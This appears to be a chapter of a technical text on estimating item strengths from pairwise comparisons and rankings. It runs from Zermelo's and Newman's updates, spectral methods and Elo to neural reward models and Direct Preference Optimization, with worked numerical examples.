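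One gradient descent step takes about as much computation as a sweep of Zermelo's or Newman's update, because all three methods pass once through the compared pairs. Gradient descent uses a single η for every item, and it must be small enough for the items with the most comparisons, so the scores of rarely compared items hardly move. Fang and colleagues ran the three methods on one simulated and three real datasets. Newman's update needed the fewest passes on all four. Zermelo's also clearly beat gradient descent on the real data, but gradient descent was competitive on the simulated graph, which was evenly connected.

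Newton's method also uses the second derivatives, which show how fast each gap closes as the scores change. In the example, successive steps bring A's strength to 2.30, 2.89 and 3.00, and the error roughly squares with each further step. Each step requires solving a system of n linear equations, which Newman says takes time of order n³. With a few dozen items this is quick, and Newton's method is usually the fastest choice. With the 9,097 photographs, each step takes about 7.5 × 10¹¹ operations, while a sweep visits at most 247,531 pairs. Software that exploits the many pairs with no comparisons can reduce this work, but it is more complicated to write than a one-line update.

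### Spectral methods

Spectral methods use a random walk among the items instead of the likelihood. In Rank Centrality, introduced by Negahban, Oh and Shah, the walk moves from item i to item j with probability proportional to the share of comparisons between i and j that j won. The walk therefore tends to move towards items that win more often, and the long-run share of time it spends at each item is the estimate of that item's strength.

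If the model holds, this gives the right answer, because the flows between any two items balance. The flow from i to j and the flow from j to i are both s_i × s_j / (s_i + s_j). In the three-item example, the walker leaves A for B at a relative rate of 0.25 and returns at 0.75, so A must have three times B's share of the time. The shares are 9/13, 3/13 and 1/13, which are the strengths 3, 1 and 1/3 rescaled to sum to 1.

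Real results never fit the model this exactly, so the walk and the likelihood give different estimates. Suppose A beat B in all four of their comparisons, B beat C in all four of theirs, and C beat A in two of ten. Luce Spectral Ranking, by Maystre and Grossglauser, uses the number of wins as the walk's rate of moving between items, which is equivalent to Rank Centrality when all compared pairs have met equally often. It gives A, B and C strengths of 3.30, 0.55 and 0.55, which makes B and C equal. The maximum-likelihood estimates are 3, 1 and 1/3, which make B three times as strong as C.

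Iterated Luce Spectral Ranking removes the difference by repeating the calculation until the strengths converge to the maximum-likelihood estimate. Fang and colleagues explain that Newman's form of the condition is also the balance equation of a random walk whose rate from i to j is w_ji / (s_i + s_j). Each round computes these rates from the latest strengths and solves for the walk's long-run shares, which give the new strengths. For the results above, the second round gives 3.26, 1.04 and 0.30, and the third gives 3.00, 1.04 and 0.32.

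A single round is therefore a quick approximation or a good starting point. On large datasets, stopping there may lose no precision. According to Fang and colleagues, a two-step version with suitably estimated weights can match the precision of maximum likelihood as the data grow, if the model is right and the comparison graph is regular enough.

### Elo ratings as gradient steps

The Elo system used in chess processes one game at a time. After i plays j, it changes the ratings by

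r_i ← r_i + k (y − p_ij),  r_j ← r_j − k (y − p_ij)

where y is 1 if i won and 0 if i lost, and k is a fixed step size. The quantity y − p_ij is the derivative of that one game's log-likelihood. An Elo update is therefore a step of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the full gradient from one record at a time.

Such ratings keep fluctuating around the estimate instead of converging to it. Suppose A's score is the correct 1.10 above B's, and k is 0.1. A win, which has probability 0.75, adds 0.025 to A's score, and a loss subtracts 0.075. The average change is zero, but every game changes the rating. The final ratings also depend on the order of the games, while the likelihood does not.

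Elo-style updates with a constant k give recent games more weight, which is an advantage when players improve or decline. For a fixed dataset of items that do not change, this weighting only adds noise. To get the maximum-likelihood estimate from Elo-style updates, one should go through the records many times in random order and shrink k along the way, but Newman's update is simpler.

### Rankings of more than two items

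Sometimes a judge ranks K items at once. The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The judge picks the best item with probability proportional to its strength, then picks the best of the remaining items in the same way, and continues until one is left:

P(1st, 2nd, …, Kth) = Πₖ s₍ₖ₎ / (s₍ₖ₎ + s₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + s₍K₎),  k = 1, …, K − 1

Here s₍ₖ₎ is the strength of the item in position k. With two items this is the Bradley–Terry model. If A, B and C have strengths 3, 1 and 1/3, the ranking A, B, C has probability 3/4.33 × 1/1.33 = 0.52.

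The common shortcut is to split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and fit a Bradley–Terry model as if the pairs were separate comparisons. For the ranking A, B, C, this gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.51. The split model also gives 11% of its probability to two circular outcomes that no ranking can produce: A over B, B over C and C over A, and the reverse. It also overstates the amount of evidence, since it counts a ranking of ten items as 45 independent comparisons when the judge made nine choices.

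Splitting rankings into pairs still recovers the right strengths with enough data, because under the Plackett–Luce model the probability that i ranks above j is s_i / (s_i + s_j), whatever other items are present. Zhu and colleagues compare the split and full-likelihood estimates for linear scores, which include separate scores for every item as a special case. They show that both converge to the true values at the same rate, but the full-likelihood estimate has the smaller variance in large samples. This result assumes that judges choose from the top down, as the model describes. OpenAI had already used the split version to train the reward model for InstructGPT, its 2022 instruction-following language model.

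The full version is no harder to compute. Each stage of a ranking is a choice among the items still left, so Zermelo's update becomes the number of stages that item i won, divided by the sum of 1/(total strength of the items still left) over all stages in which i was still left. Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025), in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, also extend Newman's update to rankings. On seven real datasets, Zermelo's update needed between 1.8 and 70 times as many sweeps as the extended Newman update. The ratio was smallest for 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and largest for 153 students' rankings of seven courses.

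Yeung and colleagues also fitted both likelihoods to 80% of the rankings and predicted the other 20%. The full likelihood predicted better on every real dataset except a 2009 election at the American Psychological Association, where the two were about equal. They scored both sets of predictions with the Plackett–Luce formula. This scoring favours the method that maximises that formula in training, so the test is weaker evidence of how people rank.

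### Choosing a method

The number of items matters more than the number of comparisons, because repeated comparisons of the same pair can be combined into two counts. The American football data have 35,741 plays but only 32 teams, so at most 496 pairs. Fang and colleagues list EdNet, a log of students' answers, with 95 million records and almost 800,000 students and questions, which is too many for a dense n³ step.

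| Size and shape of the data | Method |
|---|---|
| Up to a few hundred items | Newton's method, or any logistic-regression software |
| Thousands of items or more | Newman's update, one item at a time |
| Two groups compared only with each other | Newman's update, going through all of one group and then all of the other |
| Hardware that must update all items at once | Zermelo's update, which still never lowers the likelihood |
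| Weakly linked clusters | Newman's update, with a check of expected against observed wins before stopping |
| A rough answer or a starting point | One round of Luce Spectral Ranking |
| Results that keep arriving, or strengths that drift | Elo |
| Rankings of three or more items | The Plackett–Luce form of Newman's update |

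## Fitting a neural reward model to recorded comparisons

When every item has its own score, Newman's update converges to the maximum of the likelihood. No known method guarantees reaching the maximum for a neural reward model, which has millions or billions of parameters. Training raises the log-likelihood in small steps until someone stops it, so the estimate depends on the training choices as well as the data.

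### From language model to reward model

A language model turns the text it has read into a list of numbers, called a representation, and multiplies that list by a large matrix to get one number for every token that could come next. To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model that already follows instructions, remove this matrix and put a single row of weights in its place. The score is then

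r(x, y) = w·h(x, y) + b

where h is the representation at the last token of the response, w is the new row of weights and b is a constant that cancels in every comparison. If representations have 4,096 numbers and the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, this replaces about 524 million weights with 4,097.

For each record, the same network r scores the prompt x with the preferred response y⁺ and then with the rejected response y⁻. The loss is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, describes this method, and *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) still treats it as standard.

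### What one pair contributes

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, start from the gradient of this loss with respect to all the parameters θ:

∇loss = −(1 − σ(d)) · ∇( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

The last factor gives the direction that raises the preferred response's score relative to the rejected response's. The factor 1 − σ(d) is the probability that the model currently assigns to the wrong answer, and it scales the step.

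| Score difference d | Probability of the recorded label | Loss | Factor 1 − σ(d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |

Other things being equal, a pair the model ranks wrongly by 2 points produces a gradient about 49 times as large as a pair it ranks correctly by 4. Training therefore soon concentrates on the pairs the model still ranks wrongly, and some of those count as wrong only because the annotator made a mistake.

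In practice the optimiser takes one step per small batch of pairs, using the gradient averaged over that batch. With a batch size of 32, one pass (an epoch) through the 40,476 pairs of HelpSteer3-Preference takes 1,265 steps.

The gradient for the final row of weights, w, also depends on how far apart the pair's two representations are. Its length is (1 − σ(d)) times the distance between them. Take two pairs with d = 0, one with representations a distance 1 apart and the other a distance 3 apart. If only w changes, a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 widens the first pair's score difference by 0.05 and the second's by 0.45. Xie and colleagues found that in RewardBench, a benchmark of labelled pairs, the pairs testing reasoning had the closest representations. This makes sense, since a correct program and one with a single fatal bug look much alike.

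Their remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the ratio of that pair's distance to a running average of the distances. With Gemma 2B and 80,000 training pairs, this raised accuracy on the reasoning pairs from 75.4% to 80.7%. Without the running average, accuracy fell to 65.0%. A weight that depends on the two responses but not on the label leaves the target unchanged as long as the network can represent the true preferences. If the network can't, the weights affect which mistakes it makes.

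### How far this is from maximum likelihood

When the score is linear in fixed features, the loss is convex, so any sensible optimiser reaches the same minimum. When training also changes the features, the loss is no longer convex, and the result can depend on the starting weights and the order of the batches. The network can also represent only some scoring functions, and developers often penalise large weights or scores.

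Sun and colleagues prove that a network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss recovers the true score differences as the number of comparisons grows. They assume that training gets close enough to the lowest possible loss, and they call it "unrealistic" to expect training to reach that minimum exactly. Their theorem also requires a smooth true reward and a network with bounded, mostly zero weights that takes fixed representations as input. The result gives a reason to think the method is sound, but it doesn't cover a language model whose layers are all being trained.

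Unlike these other departures, early stopping is usually an improvement. A network that can get every training label right has no finite maximum-likelihood estimate, as explained earlier, so training has to stop at some point.

### One label per pair invites overconfidence

Suppose 73% of judges would prefer the better response in each pair, and the dataset records one judge's vote per pair. The best possible prediction is 0.73, which gives an average loss of 0.58. A large network can instead memorise the recorded votes and score each recorded winner 4 points above the loser, which reduces its training loss to 0.018. On fresh votes about the same pairs, its loss is 1.59, much worse than the 0.69 from predicting 0.5 for every pair.

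*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) gives an example with three items whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare the first item with the second 1,000 times, and with the third only once. The third item wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and if it does, the maximum-likelihood estimate puts it infinitely far above the other two. Anyone using the estimate to choose the best item would then choose the wrong one because of a single comparison.

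The most direct remedy is to keep every annotator's vote when the dataset includes them. If three of four annotators preferred A, fitting those votes does not push the score difference beyond log 3 ≈ 1.10. Most datasets publish only one label per pair, so developers limit the problem in other ways.

**Few epochs.** The InstructGPT reward model tended to overfit after a single epoch. Zhu and colleagues saw test loss start rising after one or two epochs in networks of 125 million to 3 billion parameters, trained on HH-RLHF with simulated labels. They also show why stopping early helps. If all scores start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset moves each item's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. In the three-item example with the unlucky vote, these net wins would be about 461, −462 and 1, so the step ranks the first item highest and barely moves the third.

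By the same arithmetic, early stopping makes an item's score depend on how often judges saw it as well as how good it is. An item that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons has 200 net wins, and an item that won 9 of 10 has 8, so one step puts the first far ahead even though the second has the better record.

**Soft labels.** Zhu and colleagues' own method updates the labels along with the model. After each epoch, the new label is (1 − β) times the old one plus β times the model's predicted probability. If the label is 1, the prediction is 0.6 and β is 0.7, the new label is 0.3 + 0.42 = 0.72. The gap between label and prediction, which sets the size of the gradient, falls from 0.4 to 0.12. Pairs that resemble many others reach sensible predictions before their labels soften, while the labels of isolated pairs move towards 0.5.

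In the HH-RLHF experiments, the test loss kept falling under this method after ordinary training had begun to overfit. The labels came from a larger reward model trained on the same dataset, so their noise followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, which real annotators' noise may not. Training with this method must still be stopped at some point. In Zhu and colleagues' analysis of a single pair, training settles only at a label of one half and a score difference of zero, so training indefinitely would erase everything learned. Their guarantee requires β times the number of epochs to be much smaller than 1, but the network experiments used β = 0.7. In those experiments, the team returned to the best checkpoint (saved copy of the model) at the end of each epoch, which probably helped.

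**Label smoothing** is a simpler method that replaces every label of 1 with 1 − ε. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a pair is lowest at d = log 9 ≈ 2.2. This limits the model's confidence, but it also distorts estimates that needed no correction. A true preference probability of 0.73 becomes a target of 0.68, which shrinks the estimated score difference from 1 to 0.78 however much data there is.

**Score centring** adds a penalty that pulls the sum of the scores in each batch towards zero, which fixes the additive constant. It does not directly limit the differences between scores, since scores of 10 and −10 sum to zero, so any effect on overconfidence must be indirect.

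**Margins** use graded labels. If the annotator called a response "much better", the loss becomes −log σ(d − m) for some positive m. At d = 2, the gradient with respect to d has magnitude 0.12 for an ordinary pair and 0.5 for a pair with m = 2. Another version multiplies the ordinary loss by m, so a pair with m = 3 counts as three ordinary records. Both versions use information that a bare label lacks, but neither stops the scores from growing without limit, and subtracting a margin makes them grow further.

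Xie and colleagues compared most of these losses on the same 80,000 pairs. The figures are percentages of RewardBench pairs ranked correctly, averaged over its four categories:

| Change to the Bradley–Terry loss | Gemma 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 | 75.2 |
| Margin subtracted from d | 71.2 | 74.2 |
| Loss multiplied by the margin | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| Label smoothing | 70.0 | 74.4 |
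| Batch scores centred on zero | 72.2 | not reported |
| Pairs reweighted by distance (NormBT) | 73.6 | 77.0 |

Only the team's own method beat the plain loss on both models, and the team had tuned the plain loss's learning rate carefully. They suspect that the margins hurt because the grades were noisy. The test is a poor one for label smoothing, because accuracy depends only on the sign of d and smoothing is meant to correct its size. A later section covers calibration, which is whether the probabilities are right.

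### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. Developers can take the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They can also average the models' weights into a single network, which takes less compute to run.

Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, compared the first three with a single reward model on tests of helpfulness and harmlessness. The single model averaged 42.7%, and the ensembles averaged 41.9%, 41.1% and 41.6%. This is disappointing, since ensembles multiply the training compute. Ensembles are also used to flag responses whose scores shouldn't be trusted, but *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) points out that all the members can make the same errors on responses unlike the training data. With a fixed dataset,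 every member has also learned from the same mistaken labels.

Lochab and Zhang's alternative keeps the reward model frozen and trains a small network on top, less than 3% of its size, to estimate how plausible each score is for a given representation. At test time, the score moves towards the most plausible value. This raised the average to 46.0%. To train the network, they drop every pair where the original model's ranking contradicts the label, about 25% of the data. This removes many bad labels, but also pairs where the annotator was right and the model was wrong.

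### Batches, ties and grades

If a judge ranks nine responses to a prompt, the ranking gives 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. OpenAI's team found that when they shuffled all such pairs into one dataset, the network overfit in a single pass, because it was in effect trained on each response many times. They instead put all of a prompt's pairs into the same batch element, so that the pairs contribute to one update together. This also takes less computation, because the network scores each of the nine responses once, instead of producing 72 scores for 36 separate pairs.

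Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a vote for each side. The loss for a tie is then −½ log σ(d) − ½ log σ(−d), where d is the difference between the two scores, and it is lowest at d = 0. Its gradient with respect to d is σ(d) − ½, so training on a tie moves the two scores closer together. When the scores differ by 2 points, the gradient's magnitude is 0.38, about three times that for a win the model already predicts by the same margin.

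Grades can also change what the model outputs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* keeps the language model's original output layer and uses it to give a probability for each of several ratings. The probability that A beats B is the probability that a rating drawn for A is higher than one drawn for B. Suppose the ratings 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for A, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for B. A wins with probability 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.63, B wins with probability 0.11, and they tie with probability 0.26. Since the loss counts only outright wins, training pushes the two responses' ratings towards opposite ends of the scale.

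Some training pairs also have labels of "good", "normal" or "bad", and an added loss term pushes each response's score into the matching part of the scale. This makes scores comparable across prompts, which pairwise labels alone can't do. The effect on ranking is small. In four models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, average accuracy on three benchmarks rose by 0.3 to 1.0 points, but accuracy on RewardBench fell for all four.

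### Frozen features, and a test of 12,000 set-ups

Developers can train the whole network or freeze the language model and fit only a small function of its representations. If that function is linear, the loss is convex again and the checks for a finite estimate apply. Freezing also reduces the compute needed for training. But if the frozen representations hardly distinguish a correct proof from a flawed one, a small function of them will have difficulty scoring the two differently. Training the whole network can make their representations more distinct, but it also gives the model more freedom to memorise labels.

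Cheapness let Sun and colleagues run more than 12,000 experiments, using about 6,000 hours of processor time. They wanted to know whether a reward model needs the Bradley–Terry loss at all. To choose the best of several responses, a developer needs the scores only in the right order, and any function that preserves the order will do. Their alternative ignores the pairing and trains an ordinary classifier to tell winners from losers:

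loss = −log σ( s(x, y⁺) ) − log σ( −s(x, y⁻) )

The score s is the classifier's log-odds that a response is a winner. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so it is the same for scores of 5 and 3 as for 1 and −1. Training the classifier, however, pushes the winner's score above zero and the loser's below it, so a good answer that lost to a better one is pushed down like a bad answer.

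The set-up was as follows:

- **Responses.** Six language models, three of them fine-tuned versions of the other three, each wrote ten responses to about 42,000 training prompts from each of the two halves of HH-RLHF, "helpful" and "harmless".
- **Labels.** An existing "golden" reward model stood in for the annotators. It favoured the response that it scored higher with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap between its two scores. Varying β gave between 5% and 38% wrong labels.
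- **Reward models.** The team trained small three-layer networks on frozen Gemma 2B representations with each loss, and also a classifier made of decision trees. They used 5,000 to 40,000 labels and repeated every run with five random seeds.
- **Test.** Each reward model picked the best of 500 new responses to a prompt, and the golden model scored the pick.

The classifiers did better overall and at every dataset size. Their performance also fell less as the labels got noisier. Bradley–Terry training did better when fewer than about 10% of the labels were wrong.

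This is surprising because the labels came from the Bradley–Terry formula itself, so the model's worse performance must come from fitting it to limited, noisy data. The result may not carry over to full training, where the network is far larger, and the team used one default configuration throughout instead of tuning each method. The classifier's score also no longer estimates the log-odds that one given response beats another, so it is better suited to choosing a response than to predicting how a vote will split.

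The same experiments tested labels for pairs whose responses answer *different* prompts. These pairs produced better reward models than same-prompt pairs, especially when responses to the same prompt were similar in quality. Sun and colleagues explain that responses to different prompts tend to differ more in score, which makes the labels more reliable. But a human annotator might struggle to say whether a recipe is better than a proof, and the simulation does not model any added difficulty in comparing across prompts. If the golden models were trained on same-prompt pairs, as most reward models are, their training data never determined how scores compare across prompts.

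### Reward models that reason before judging

A scalar reward model scores a response directly. A generative reward model writes out its reasoning before judging the response, which may help when spotting an error takes several steps. Which type does better has so far depended heavily on the benchmark. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* lists DeepSeek's results for two 27-billion-parameter models. Across four benchmarks, the scalar model scored 68.6% and the generative model 69.9%, but the scalar model led by 7 points on one benchmark and trailed by 11 on another.

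Most training methods for these models use reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for picking the recorded winner and 0 otherwise. This maximises the average probability of picking the recorded winner, whereas maximum likelihood maximises the average *logarithm* of that probability. The choice of objective matters most for pairs that the model gets badly wrong. If the probability is a logistic function of a score difference and equals 0.05, the gradient with respect to that difference is 0.95 under maximum likelihood and 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 under the reward.

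Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, go back to the likelihood. Their model reads one response, writes some reasoning o, and then faces the question "Is this response good?" The probability of "Yes" depends on what the reasoning said. The dataset contains no reasoning, so the strength of a response has to be an average over everything the model might have written:

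p(y) = average over o of P("Yes" | y, o)

P(y⁺ preferred) = p(y⁺) / ( p(y⁺) + p(y⁻) )

This is the Bradley–Terry model with p as the strength. The average has far too many terms to compute, and it sits inside a logarithm, so the gradient needs an approximation too. Writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two strengths, the exact gradient of the loss is

−( p⁻ / (p⁺ + p⁻) ) · ( ∇log p⁺ − ∇log p⁻ )

The first factor is again the probability of the wrong answer. To estimate both factors, the team samples four pieces of reasoning for each response. Suppose these give "Yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 for the preferred response, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 for the rejected one. The averages are 0.6 and 0.3, so the estimated preference probability is 0.67 and the first factor is 0.33. Each piece of reasoning for the preferred response is weighted in proportion to its "Yes" probability, which gives weights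 of 0.375, 0.333, 0.25 and 0.042. In proportion to these weights, the update raises the probability of each piece of reasoning and of "Yes" after it. It lowers the corresponding probabilities for the rejected response.

The estimate approaches the true gradient as the number of samples grows, but with four samples it is biased because it divides by an uncertain average. The implementation adds another approximation by passing the weights for the reasoning through GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm that rescales rewards within each group of samples and limits the size of each update.

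The preference data stay fixed, but the judge generates new text at every training step, so the fit still requires sampling even though it is offline.

Feng and colleagues trained for two epochs on 14,000 to 20,000 pairs per task. With Llama 3.2 3B, their accuracies compare as follows with those of an ordinary scalar reward model:

| Task | Scalar Bradley–Terry | Reasoning, trained on the likelihood |
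|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 69.2 | 70.5 |
| Following instructions | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Mathematics | 77.2 | 81.6 |

The first gain is within the sampling error of a 1,000-pair test, but the last is large enough to take seriously. When the team removed the factor p⁻/(p⁺ + p⁻), so that every pair had equal weight, accuracy fell to 59.1% on the first task and 62.1% in mathematics, well below the scalar model. Reinforcement learning on correct picks also did worse than the scalar model. With Qwen2.5 7B it reached only 53.7% in mathematics, against 85.4% for the likelihood method. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from fitting the right objective, since reasoning trained on the wrong one lowered accuracy. The likelihood method also takes more computation, because each training pair needs eight pieces of reasoning of up to 1,000 tokens, while a scalar model processes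 only the two responses.

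## Estimating the reward through a language model's own probabilities

Developers usually fit a reward model so they can use it to train a language model. They first estimate the scores from comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to make the language model, or policy, write responses that score highly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) merged these two stages in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Their method, DPO, still fits the Bradley–Terry model to recorded pairs by maximum likelihood, but it computes each score from the policy's own probabilities. Fitting the scores therefore also trains the policy, and the policy generates no text during training.

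### From a penalised reward to a likelihood

The derivation starts from the goal of the reinforcement-learning stage. For each prompt x, the policy π should maximise

J(π) = E_π[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E_π is the average over responses drawn from π, and π_ref is the reference policy, a frozen copy of the starting model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the same responses. It is zero when the two policies match and positive otherwise. The KL penalty, scaled by β, discourages the policy from moving to responses where the estimated reward may be wrong.

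This problem has an exact solution. Define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where the partition function Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

and substituting this for r in the goal leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy.

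Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the three terms of the sum are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48, so Z is 2.79 and the best policy has probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53.

Both responses in a record answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) cancels from the difference between their rewards and nobody has to compute it. (The next section covers models where the sum does not cancel, including methods that compare a response with many alternatives.) What remains of each reward is the implicit reward, β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). Rafailov and colleagues put the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, which gives the loss for one record:

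−log σ( β log( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

In the three-response example, the implicit rewards of the best policy are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the true rewards minus 1.03. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one shifted version of this form if π_ref gives every response a positive probability and π can be any distribution. The policy's probabilities must sum to one, which removes the usual freedom to add a constant to the rewards for each prompt.

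### One loss value

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and a language model can compute these for recorded text without generating anything. Take a pair with the following values and β = 0.1:

| | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability under π_ref | −42 | −40 |
| Log-probability under π_θ | −40 | −45 |
| Change | +2 | −5 |
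| Implicit reward (β times the change) | 0.2 | −0.5 |

The difference d between the implicit rewards is 0.7, so the model gives the recorded label a probability of σ(0.7) = 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. Training starts with π_θ equal to π_ref, so every pair initially has implicit rewards of zero and a loss of 0.69.

The gradient of the loss is

−β (1 − σ(d)) · ( ∇log π_θ(y⁺|x) − ∇log π_θ(y⁻|x) )

The factor 1 − σ(d) gives more weight to wrongly ranked pairs, as it does for a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the language model degenerate.

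β determines how far the policy must move to fit a given preference. If 73% of judges prefer y⁺, its implicit reward should be 1 higher than that of y⁻. With β = 0.1, the default in the original experiments, fitting this preference means multiplying the odds of writing y⁺ rather than y⁻ by e^10, or about 22,000. With β = 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries, the factor is about 7.4.

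### What the equivalence with reward modelling needs

With perfect optimisation, DPO finds the same policy as an ideal two-stage method if three conditions hold:

- **The policy can express the optimum.** Some setting of θ must make π_θ equal to π*.
- **The preference probabilities are right.** The labels must follow the Bradley–Terry model, with enough of them to reveal the probabilities.
- **The comparisons reach the relevant responses.** As *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows, even unlimited data makes the fitted preferences correct only for responses that the data-collecting policy could produce.

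A real language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so it can't express every distribution over them. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives a small example of the problem this can cause. Three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The policy being trained has a single parameter θ, and its probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising the first response's probability therefore always lowers the second's, although a good policy would favour both over the third.

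Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. With β = 1, DPO fits that pair correctly by setting θ to about 1. The policy's probabilities become 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24, so the best response becomes the least likely, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. The two-stage method, given an accurate reward model, would set θ to about −1, giving the best response a probability of 0.66 and raising the average reward to 2.42.

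More data of the same kind would not help DPO here. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited labels, DPO picks the implicit reward whose preference probabilities are closest to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often it was compared. The weights matter only if the policy can't express the true reward, in which case they determine which pairs the policy gets wrong. In the example, a dataset consisting mostly of comparisons between the first two responses would move θ in the right direction.

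Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of every response in the dataset, so that the policy no longer has to account for the whole reward. A penalty restricts these numbers to adjustments that would leave the two-stage optimum unchanged, at least when β is large. The method depends heavily on this penalty because n comparisons add 2n numbers, enough to fit every label without changing the policy. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, rose from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO.

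### Responses that nobody compared

Return to A, B and C, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and suppose that judges compared only A and B. B won 73% of a very large number of comparisons. With β = 1, the DPO loss is lowest when the policy's probability of B is 1.63 times its probability of A. Many policies satisfy this:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never writes C | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0 |
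| The true optimum, if C's reward is 2 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Almost always writes C | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.98 |

With one recorded pair per prompt, the loss contains no term for any other response, so all three have exactly the same loss, even if C is gibberish. The starting point, the optimiser and how the network's parameters link C to the other responses determine which one training reaches.

A separate reward model has no data on C either, but the reinforcement-learning stage applies the KL penalty to whatever the policy writes, including C. The policy would give C a probability of 0.98 only if the reward model scored C about 5.8 points above A. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) proves a theorem about this difference. DPO needs "global coverage", meaning that the reference policy gives reasonable probability to everything that any policy in the class might write. *Coverage Improvement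 and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) summarises the result as showing that the two-stage method needs only local coverage, which concerns policies close to the reference. Global coverage isn't sufficient for DPO, though. In the example by Gopalan and colleagues, DPO fails even though the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third.

This problem is worse when each pair has only one label, because the loss can then approach zero as the probability of y⁻ does, even if y⁺ also becomes improbable and most of the probability goes to responses outside the dataset. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) cites a proof that DPO can converge to such a degenerate policy. Pessimistic variants of DPO, which a later section covers, are designed to prevent this.

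### When the preferred response becomes less probable

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two changes in log-probability. In the worked pair, the log-probabilities changed by +2 and −5. Changes of −5 and −12 would give the same loss of 0.40, although y⁺ would be about 150 times less probable than before training.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls it likelihood displacement when training reduces the loss but the average log-probability of the preferred responses falls. This fall is sometimes correct. In the first three-response example, B beats A 73% of the time, yet the best policy lowers B's probability from 0.30 to 0.29 to give more to C, which is even better. The danger is that training can instead move probability from the preferred response to a worse one.

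The team found that this happens even in very simple training runs, with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely were harmless variants such as lowercase "yes".

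A simplified model with one number per token shows how "Yes" can gain. Let the numbers be +1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −2 for "Never", and let each token's probability be proportional to e^(h × number), where training adjusts h. Favouring "No" over "Never" means raising h. Raising it from −0.5 to 0.5 changes the probabilities as follows:

| h | "Yes" | "No" | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
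| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |

"No" is now more probable than "Never", matching the label, but the probability of "Yes" rose the most. In a real model, each token has a long vector instead of one number, and the update pushes towards the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, they mostly cancel, and what remains may point towards an unrelated or opposite token.

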